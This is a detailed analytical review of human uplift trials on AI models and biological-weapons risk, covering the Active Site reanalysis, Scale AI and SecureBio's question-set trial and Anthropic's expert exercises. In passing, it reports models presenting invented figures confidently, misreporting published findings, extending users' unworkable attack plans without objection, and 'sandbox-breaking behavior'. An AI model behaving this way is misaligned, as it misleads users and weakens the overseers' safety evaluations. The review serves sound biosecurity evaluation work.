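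The step came at the start of the DNA assembly task, when participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. They could make both choices entirely at a computer, and the researchers expected models to be good at this if the user gave them enough context. Anyone who chose wrongly would fail the task, however skilled they were with their hands.

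Active Site had counted people as choosing correctly if the materials they requested included the right pieces. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 met that standard. Only 12 of those 56 made both of the required products, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work, which looked like good evidence that tacit knowledge was the obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore read the participants' laboratory notebooks and recorded what each person had used in their last attempt. Of these participants, 27 had used a wrong combination, including the four Active Site had already counted as wrong. Four others had the right pieces but joined them by the wrong method.

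| Model-assisted arm | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | – | 29 |
| Made both products | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who chose correctly | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not finish, 31 had an unworkable plan in their last attempt and 17 had a workable one. The recount also weakens a point Active Site had stressed in the models' favour, that the model-assisted arm was ahead at every step of this task except the last. One of those steps was requesting the correct materials, which was a poor sign that someone knew which ones to use.

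Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on stage could be "as high as" 41%, because people with bad plans might have failed at that stage anyway. There is some reason to think many would have, since participants varied widely in ability and those who planned well were probably more able in general.

Suppose all 60 people had started with a workable plan. If the 31 who chose wrongly were as capable at the bench as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded, or 41%. If the 31 were half as likely to succeed, the total would be about 18, or 31%. If none of the 31 could have done the bench work, the total would be 12, or 20%. The sample is also small, so even for people like the 29, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 26% to 59%.

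Judging people by their last attempt adds some error in both directions. The recount would class someone as a planning failure if they began with the right plan, failed at the bench, and then changed the plan because they wrongly blamed it. It would class someone as a bench failure if they corrected their plan only in the final week and had no time to practise.

These figures come only from people with models, so they do not measure uplift. In the control arm, 14 of 76 people (18%) completed the task. If a model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, 32% of the model-assisted arm would have finished, which is 1.75 times the control arm's rate. If the 31 had succeeded at half that 41% rate, the ratio would be 1.3. Good advice on this step could therefore have turned a slight deficit into a gain, though its size depends on how skilled those 31 people were.

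### Asking newer models the same questions

Rodriguez and colleagues also replayed participants' questions on models from 2026. The mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that the newer models did not make, and had handled poorly written prompts much less well. The researchers concluded that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

The finding about prompts may matter more than the one about mistakes. Hong and colleagues had objected that many automated tests use questions written by experts in technical language, so a high score does not show that a novice would get the same help. A replay avoids this problem by using the novices' own words. If newer models can answer poorly written questions well, their users need less skill at prompting, and having had only a short training course limits them less.

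Better answers in a replay don't prove that participants would get better results in a laboratory. In a real conversation, each question depends on the previous answer, so a participant who got good advice at the start would have asked different questions later. A replay also leaves out what people do with the advice, including whether they believe it and can carry it out.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an automated test of planning for similar laboratory work, has the same limits. The paper warns that the test does not measure whether models improve results in the laboratory, and that scientists normally use a model through back-and-forth, not a single fixed question. The test's simulator also reports only the first error that would stop a plan from working, so it is unknown whether the later steps would have succeeded. Likewise, the first mistake made by each of the 31 participants with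 unworkable plans hid any they would have made later.

The choice of step also favoured the wrong-advice explanation, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose it partly as the kind of work on which they expected a model to help most. The recount doesn't explain why 31% of the model-assisted arm failed at growing cells, where participants had obtained usable instructions.

### Is inexperience a barrier?

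Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio published a broader argument against relying on tacit knowledge for protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty, and they rank the skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
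| Carrying out a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement listed at the bottom of the table is a barrier to novices. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, and that these are easier to acquire because training materials are widely available, people become competent within weeks and many protocols tolerate mistakes. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year.

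Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI takes the opposite view in *Tacit Knowledge*. Olvera points out that published protocols have been available for decades, and argues that the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn as plumbers and surgeons do, by failing repeatedly while someone experienced watches. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts even to measure small volumes of liquid. If carrying out the protocols is the hard part, AI can give only limited help for now.

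Degrees and student competitions are weak evidence about what a novice can do alone, because most of those students had teachers, and Olvera considers teaching essential. Active Site's trial is a better test because nobody taught the participants the tasks. Even in the control arm, most people learned to measure liquids accurately and more than half grew cells. Hong and colleagues note that growing cells was expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. On these basic skills, the trial supports Jia and colleagues.

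On the harder tasks, failures at the bench remained common even after the recount. Of the 29 people with access to models who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 (59%) still failed. Some may have had bad advice about later steps or run out of time, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not explain all 17 failures, but better planning alone would not have made most of these novices successful.

These failures also don't refute Jia and colleagues, who allow weeks to months for learning to carry out a protocol. Participants had the equivalent of about four weeks of full-time work, split among five tasks. The trial shows that inexperience held people back over that period, but not whether it would stop someone who kept working for a year.

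The two sides also disagree about which skills an attacker would need. The Hindustan Times calls troubleshooting a delicate virology experiment an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. Jia and colleagues would say that this depends on the failure, since beginners can learn to recognise the common ones within months. A trial with harmless, simplified tasks can't show which kind of failure would stop a real attacker.

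A future trial could separate the effects of bad planning and poor bench skills by giving a third group the internet and a correct written plan, but no model. If that group did much better than the ordinary control group, planning would be a major obstacle, and a model that planned accurately could remove it. If it did only a little better, better written advice would probably not help much either. Researchers would also need to record what people used in every attempt, so they could tell whether someone started with a wrong plan or abandoned their original plan after a failure at the bench.

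## Scale AI and SecureBio's trial on biology question sets

Researchers can study planning and troubleshooting without a laboratory by giving novices written problems about experiments. The American data company Scale AI and SecureBio did this in a trial published in February 2026, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means done on a computer). Novices with models did far better than novices without them, whereas Hong and colleagues found no gain from using models on their main laboratory outcome. But on most of the question sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models.

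### Who took part and what they did

The trial had 57 participants. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months in 2025. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task.

Zhang and colleagues classed people as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. This screening was loose, since one person in the control arm later mentioned drawing on past wet-lab work. The participants weren't typical AI users either. Most of those who answered written questions were in-person staff, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

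| Task set | Subject | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
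| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming tasks in biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

For the virology test, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review and editing, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. About two thirds of the remaining questions include an image.

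The ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with models and without them, so each served as their own control. Two people usually attempted each question. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to a task and an arm, with about 15 people per task. Every half hour, participants entered their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last entry.

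Participants in the model-assisted arm could use several companies' models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it. Once an hour, participants could also ask Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports.

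The control arm could use the internet but not language models, and searched with a setting that leaves out AI summaries. Compliance depended largely on trust, because the trial's platform logged every use of the models on it but the researchers could not rule out that someone had opened a chatbot elsewhere. They argued that most people answering the written questions had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers. Being paid this way also gave them little reason to try hard. Secret use of models by the control arm would have made the uplift look smaller, while low effort would have made it look larger.

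### Gains on seven of the eight sets

The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues report this as novices being 4.16 times as accurate with models, but their adjusted estimates of accuracy are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.5. For someone who starts at 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models.

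The adjusted figures probably come from a regression that accounts for differences between people and between questions, like the one the researchers used to analyze participants' notes. Such a regression estimates how a typical person would do on a typical question. Easy questions raise the raw average above that estimate, which would explain why people with models had raw scores well above 17% on most sets. They averaged 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 5.1% for people without models, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 10.4%.

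The scoring magnifies these ratios. Each question on either test lists several statements, and an answer is right only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose there are five statements and a person judges each independently. Someone who judges 55% of statements correctly will get the question right 5% of the time, and someone who judges 77% correctly will get it right 27% of the time, so a moderate improvement in judgement becomes a fivefold improvement in the score. Random guessing would score 3%, so the control arm may have done little better than chance.

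The uplift remained when the researchers gave partial credit by counting how many statements each answer would need to add or remove. On this measure, people with models did better than people without them at every half-hourly check. Strict scoring also makes some sense, because one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

The results for the long tasks depend on far fewer answers. On one programming task, people with models averaged 77.8% and people without them averaged 16.7%. Those figures would fit seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six succeeding without them. On another programming task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

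Long-Form Virology was the only set without a gain. People without models averaged 58.2% and people with them 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone attempting it had received the published paper the exercise was based on, so they had to interpret a source instead of finding one. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the models added so little. If so, much of the uplift on other sets may have come from models helping people find the right information quickly. With about 15 people, though, the comparison could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

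### The comparison with experts

Four of the sets had scores from experts who had used the internet but no language models. Novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with the experts' average of 22.2%, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. The experts did better on basic laboratory techniques, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

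The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these three sets. Novices without models hardly improved their scores as they worked, but experts might have benefited more from extra time. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with models and plenty of time can outscore an expert with less time and no model.

The trial does not show that the novices became experts. One participant with access to models wrote that they mostly found answers and did not learn the underlying principles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barriers posed by both specialist expertise and tacit knowledge. But written questions can test tacit knowledge only as far as experts have put it into words.

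### Models alone did better

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 37.0% to 43.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The virology test has become the usual example of this gap. The Hindustan Times compares the experts' 22% and the assisted novices' 28% with the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored alone in spring 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for that model, excluding questions it refused to answer.

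But the novices did not have those models. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* reports the scores in the table for three models they did have: 43.8% for o3, 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for o4-mini. The novices therefore scored roughly 9 to 16 points below their own models, not 30. Even this comparison is approximate, because the models answered the full test and the novices saw only 60 of its questions. Still, someone who pasted every question into o3 and copied its answers would probably have beaten the average participant comfortably.

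Humanity's Last Exam showed the opposite result, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weak. A score of 27.8% matches five right answers out of 18, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 51%. The researchers also stopped using this set early because a few participants had found the questions posted in full online.

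### Refusals

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. This suggests that the gap wasn't mainly due to safeguards making models refuse to help the novices.

The 89.6% figure is an indirect measure. Participants wrote notes after each task, a language model labelled the notes, and 89.6% is the share of participants whose notes did not mention trouble with safeguards. The list of suggested topics for the notes did not include refusals. The published percentages for the model-assisted arm also fit a total of 77, which is more people than the whole trial had, so the researchers probably counted some participants more than once. The labelling also marked 22% of the control arm as having met a model's refusal, although they had no models, so either the labelling was unreliable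 or the label meant something else.

The questions gave models limited reason to refuse. SecureBio says the virology test covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out overtly hazardous material. The pathogen test is more sensitive. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of its questions when SecureBio tested the model alone, but few participants used Opus 4.

The trial supports the claim that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom hindered people answering these questions, but not Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. The researchers also suggest that plausible but false answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which prompt users to look elsewhere. The trial did not compare the two, and false answers would also mislead legitimate researchers whose questions looked suspicious.

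### Why people scored below their own models

Poor prompting probably accounts for some of the lost points. The automated test always included an instruction to identify every true statement. One participant complained that a model had looked for the best answers instead of all the possible ones, and another thought Claude might have missed that several answers could be right. Both participants may have left that instruction out of their prompts.

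Participants also had to decide whether to believe the models' answers, and the researchers found that 83.1% of those with models tried to verify them. On these tests, a novice who changes an answer can easily make it worse. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions completely right, and a user who can't tell which ones alters a statement in 30% of the answers. That spoils 12 of the 40 and leaves 28, plus the few wrong answers the user happens to fix. Changes at that rate would be enough to produce a score like the novices'.

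Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may defer most readily on easy questions, where the models' answers are clear and consistent.

Having several models also caused confusion, and about half of the participants (51.9%) said they were unsure which model's answer to trust. One got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a practical point and had to search elsewhere to settle it. But picking a weak model can't be the main cause of the gap, since even o4-mini scored 37% on its own.

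Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, says in the Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The participants' confidence ratings support this. Participants with models averaged only about 45% accuracy on answers they said they were completely sure of, compared with roughly 35% for equally confident participants without models.

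### What a model's own score can stand for

A user can roughly match the model's own score on written questions by giving it each question in full and copying the reply, which takes some discipline but no knowledge of biology. The model's score may therefore be closer to what a skilled user could get than the scores the trial's participants got in 2025. A skilled user might even do better than the model alone by asking follow-up questions or noticing a careless mistake.

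Scale AI concludes that a model's capability does not determine risk by itself, because much depends on how well people work with it. This fairly describes the risk at any given moment, but a developer deciding on safeguards has to plan for users who improve. The gap between 28% and 40% could close without any change to the model, as people learn when to trust it.

The models have also improved since the trial. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its own scored 64.7% on the pathogen test and 56.2% on basic laboratory techniques. Novices using such a model would probably beat this trial's scores of 41.3% and 25.3%, but we can't tell from the 2025 results how much of the model's improvement would carry over to them.

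Both kinds of score leave out the step of defining the problem, which real work requires. The experts who wrote the questions had already noticed that something was wrong, picked out the relevant details and, on many of the sets, listed the possible answers. A novice alone with a failed experiment would have to do all of that before a model could help. Someone with scientific training could describe the problem properly, and might get much more help from the same model.

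## Anthropic's trials with PhD scientists in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has been testing people with scientific training since late 2025. In its trials for Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, the typical participant has a doctorate in biology or chemistry but no background in weapons or biodefence. Such people are "less skilled" only compared with the few specialists who lead a field.

Anthropic switched from novices to PhD scientists because it needed to answer a different question. After Claude Opus 4, it treated its strongest models as though they had reached the lower threshold, now called CB-1. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says it would class the model as CB-1 by default unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. Another trial showing that novices benefit, like the one in 2025, would not have changed that classification. Anthropic still had to determine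 whether its models had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists.

Researchers can answer only part of that question with an ordinary uplift trial. Suppose generalists score 20 without a model and 50 with one, while specialists score 80. The uplift is large, but the model has not replaced the specialists. To test replacement, researchers have to compare specialists with generalists who have the model. To find out whether the model closed a gap, they also need both groups' scores without it. None of the trials described below made all of these comparisons.

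### Writing a virology protocol

In the first of these trials, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Other scientists had already published the method, so participants had to find and understand existing knowledge and fill its gaps rather than invent anything. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates". An error at any gate would make the whole procedure fail.

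Anthropic brings together three rounds of this trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). In the last round, it also had the model write five protocols alone, as an agent with extra tools.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
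| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | – | 4.0 |

Anthropic compared the Opus 4.5 group with 11 people who had only the internet, and the later Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups with another six. It reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six controls, but says only that they did better "on average" than people with Opus 4.6.

Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average number of critical failures had fallen below 1.8, a tenth of the 18 gates, but no group came near that.

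The benchmark is strict because a protocol must pass all 18 gates. If each gate had a 10% chance of failure, independently of the others, about 15% of protocols would pass them all (0.9 to the power of 18). At Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 failures, the same calculation gives 0.7%, or about one protocol in 140, and for Opus 4.6 it gives about one in 3,700. A modest fall in the average number of failures can therefore greatly increase the chance of a flawless protocol. Real failures are not independent, though. Flawless protocols will be rarer than these estimates if nearly everyone fails the same few gates, and more common if failures are concentrated among weak participants.

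Unlike the cut-offs for Opus 4, this benchmark does not depend on a noisy control average, but it doesn't measure uplift either. A group of very able biologists might average fewer than 1.8 failures without any model, so a group using a model could meet the benchmark even if the model had added nothing.

The rounds are also hard to compare with each other. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology, since it did notably better than Opus 4.5 on an automated test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic suggests the number of days may have affected the results, although everyone had the same 16 hours of working time. The rounds also used different people, and with ten in each group, a few weak participants could account for much of the gap.

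That reversal, whatever its cause, gives some idea of how much results can vary for reasons other than the model's ability. The Mythos Preview group had 1.3 fewer failures than the Opus 4.5 group, which is barely more than the one-failure gap by which Opus 4.6 trailed Opus 4.5. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is better evidence of progress, because the difference is 2.3 failures and both groups worked under the same time limits. However, Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random.

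The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone had three to five critical failures each, and all ranked at or above the middle of those that biologists wrote with the same model. The biologists seem to have added little to the model's work on this task, much like the novices who answered biology questions in Scale AI's trial. The comparison is not exact, because the model working alone had tools that the biologists did not. Still, it suggests that for written protocols of this kind, testing the model alone would have indicated a similar risk.

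Anthropic also changed its view of the trial's purpose. It first labelled the trial "ASL-4", the level above the ASL-3 safeguards already in place. By April 2026, it was listing the trial among its tests for known weapons. The new classification fits better, because reproducing published work can't show whether a model helps people design something new. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had also run an uplift trial in "creative biology", and for Mythos Preview it asked participants to devise an attack.

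### Plans for a catastrophe

Ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent with Mythos Preview's help. Anthropic would have considered a single plan notable if outside graders judged that the model had substantially improved it, that someone could credibly carry it out, and that it stood out from earlier models' results. No plan met that standard. Specialists could identify technical gaps in even the highest-rated plans. Graders also noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

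Looking for one good plan makes more sense here than averaging the results, since an attacker needs only one. But ten people are too few to rule out a worrying success rate. If a quarter of such biologists could produce a workable plan with the model, there would be about a 6% chance that none in a group of ten could.

Anthropic also compared these plans with those from its red-teaming exercise, in which experts in virology or weapons defence worked with the same model. Most of the experts produced plans that they considered largely feasible. From this comparison, Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion, that the model multiplies the abilities people already have but does not replace missing ones. This is plausible, but the experts rated their own plans, whereas outsiders graded the ten biologists' plans. People tend to rate their own work more generously, which may explain part of the difference.

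In June 2026, Anthropic gave a similar task to five teams using Mythos 5. Each team had three members: a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational expertise, and an experienced user of language models. The design was close to that of RAND's 2023 trial, except that every team had a model. Team members reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of their plans, but when reviewers tested the plans, they found critical gaps in every one. All five teams chose the same general class of agent.

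The exercise had no control arm, so its only measure of uplift was how much help participants thought they had received, which RAND had found to be a poor guide to actual help. The gaps in the plans are more informative because they show that Mythos 5 did not reliably make such a team competent. Five teams can't establish much more than that. All five chose the same agent, which suggests that the model was steering them. If so, the exercise tested the same idea with every team.

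### Chemists with and without the model

The chemistry trial for Mythos 5 had a control group. Ten chemists with PhDs each worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Outside specialists graded the results. Anthropic reports moderate uplift overall and says the model gave "significant uplift" compared with the control group. The chemists who used the model felt it had made up for expertise they lacked. Their plans were plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the practical problems of physics and scale.

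With three chemists in the control arm, a difference can be statistically significant only if the two groups' scores hardly overlap. Pairing each chemist who had the model with each one who did not gives 21 pairs. On a standard test that compares ranks, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 20 of them. That may have happened, but Anthropic published neither the scores nor a test, so "significant" may mean only that the difference was large.

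Anthropic noticed that people with more scientific expertise and more skill at prompting got more out of the model. If so, a model could provide uplift to everyone while leaving specialists as far ahead as before, or further. The chemistry trial could not test this because it had no specialists in either arm. Participants also found arithmetic mistakes, and estimates that changed when they repeated a question. The model presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so participants could tell them apart only by working out the figures again.

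### Generalists against specialists

The third exercise for Mythos 5 came closest to addressing the CB-2 question. Participants had to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Because the task was defensive, Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design, could test novel scientific work without asking anyone to design a weapon.

Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a dedicated expert in language models, and all six pairs had Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were world-leading experts on subjects central to the task. The other three were general microbiologists. After the pairs had worked for 16 hours, independent specialists graded their plans for scientific quality and feasibility. Two of the three generalist pairs scored higher than all three specialist pairs on both measures.

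Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single test, and suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". The result counts against a large remaining advantage for specialists. If specialist teams with the model normally beat generalist teams 70% of the time, generalists would take the top two places only about 5% of the time, assuming that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time.

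But the exercise doesn't show that the model removed the specialists' advantage, because nobody did the task without the model. The specialists may have had little advantage to begin with. Their knowledge might matter less in a 16-hour planning exercise than in years of research, or the generalists' partners might have been better at using the model. A convincing test would also include specialists and generalists working without the model. If the specialists did clearly better than the generalists without the model but not with it, the model would be the likely reason the advantage disappeared.

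Graders estimated that plans of this quality would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams had the equivalent of two working days. If the average estimate is right, the model made the teams about 36 times faster, but no one timed the work without AI, and the plans were untested.

### Why Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2 but had not crossed it, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Besides the crop exercise, it cited two kinds of evidence that the model might have crossed it. In an automated test, Mythos 5 predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly, and it handled training data that had misled other models. Red teamers also called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work for which they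 would otherwise have consulted a specialist.

The decision rested on two weaknesses. First, the model recombined published knowledge well but seldom produced anything reviewers considered truly new, and it favoured needlessly complicated designs. Second, it showed poor strategic judgement. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, sometimes carried out plans it had already found flaws in, and overlooked how errors accumulate over a long project. Both weaknesses are directly relevant to CB-2 because a world-leading specialist is valuable largely for having good ideas and rejecting bad ones.

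Anthropic also gave two more general reasons for caution about its results, that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests and that getting the best scientific help from a model still takes expertise in both science and language models. The first point is reasonable, because the plan was written in 16 hours and CB-2 covers everything from design to deployment. However, a developer could use it to discount almost any short test, so it can't show how close the model is to the threshold. The second point matters less for CB-2 than for CB-1, because the CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire an expert in language models, as Frontier Design did for the crop exercise.

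For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had said that it would see a meaningful sign of CB-2 if at least a third of its expert red teamers, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top uplift rating of 4, the level of a world-leading expert. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model that rating. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, but the ratings are personal judgements, and the crop exercise is evidence against it. Anthropic had acknowledged in April that its assessments were coming to depend on subjective judgement as models outgrew its more objective tests.

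The wording of CB-2 had also changed between April and June. The April version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, many models already did this by making people more productive. It said it had meant much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. The June version covers models that can substitute for scarce specialists.

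The revision affects how to read the verdict on Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and materially increase an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon. A reader could reasonably conclude that this meets the April wording. Anthropic had explained the problem before it published anything about Mythos 5, and the new wording matches how it says it had been applying the old one. Even so, a model rated "below CB-2" in June could give a capable attacker a good deal of help.

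Anthropic's choice of safeguards depended less on the verdict than one might expect because, as with Opus 4, the company acted on a danger it could not rule out. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that hand advanced biology requests to a weaker model, and offered Mythos 5's biological abilities only to users it had vetted. The classifiers offer no protection if someone steals the model, and Anthropic thought a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to it. The company kept its existing ASL-3 security while it worked on further protection.

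### The trials after Mythos 5

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it released in September 2026. Anthropic lists only automated biology results for Claude Opus 5, which was released in between. Five teams took part this time, two with specialists in plant disease and three with general microbiologists. As before, every team had the model and a partner who was an expert in using it.

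The specialist teams did slightly better than the generalist teams. Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and that the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Anthropic and Frontier Design concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise, while specialists keep a modest advantage because they notice technical details. For example, specialists noticed that several resistance genes conflicted, which the model had not mentioned.

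The change of order since June is unsurprising with so few teams, and it doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 was worse at replacing specialists. Together, the two rounds suggest that specialists and generalists with these models produce plans of similar quality on this task. They don't show how much of that similarity is due to the model. Seven of nine participants said that they could not have completed the task without the model, which suggests that it helped a great deal, but they were guessing, since they had not tried the task without it.

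For the first time, Anthropic also asked its own STEM Fellows to try to design a novel or enhanced agent. The model contributed substantially to choosing a target and refining an approach, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements. The fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. They also said the model objected to weak ideas, whereas Anthropic concluded overall that it tends to extend the user's framing. People who can recognise a weak idea may be more likely to prompt a useful objection. Similarly, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors more often, while others carried them forward.

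None of the human exercises for Mythos 5.1 compared people who had the model with people who did not. The protocol trials had control arms of 11 people and then six, the chemistry trial had three, and by September there were none. Exercises without a control arm can still show what a model does badly, and Anthropic used them mainly for that. It found the same weaknesses as in Mythos 5 and two others. Mythos 5.1 occasionally misreported the findings of published studies, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space or staff. Biologists who had rated both models scored Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or lower. Anthropic placed it below CB-2, with some uncertainty, and kept the wider safeguards it had introduced in June.

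Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, as having reached CB-1. Some information about how people worked with that model comes from a comparison with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic on two new exercises, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. The results include a figure of 15 working days for the new model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

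If those figures estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, as in June, the new model's advantage over Opus 5.5 is nearly twofold. They can't be compared with June's average of 72.5 days because the tasks were different, and a larger task would show more days saved even if the model were no better. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is more useful if both groups did the same task and were judged by the same graders, but it measures progress between models, not uplift over ordinary tools.

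Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested it before release. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5, but in early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

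Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubts that Anthropic's method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. The crop exercises give some support to that doubt. In June, generalists beat specialists and Anthropic saw its strongest sign yet of CB-2. In September, with a model Anthropic considered slightly more capable, specialists beat generalists. With five or six teams in each round, a real jump in ability could easily look like another of these swings.

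## What the trials share and where they differ

Anthropic's exercises with scientists are too small to settle much alone. Other trials can add to their evidence only if they measure similar things, and mostly they don't. The table covers nine of the main trials from 2024 to 2026 that compared people with and without a model.

| Trial | Participants | Control | Task | Time | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
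| RAND, 2024 | 36 researchers in 12 teams | Internet (4 teams) | Biological attack plan | 7 weeks | Score from 1 to 9 | 3.30 with a model, 3.52 without |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet (half of each group) | Research tasks on biological threats | 5 hours | Accuracy out of 10 | Experts +0.88, students +0.25 |
| Meta, 2024 | 62 employees | Same people with search engines | Hacking exercise | 1 hour per exercise | Phases completed | Non-experts +22%, experts −6% |
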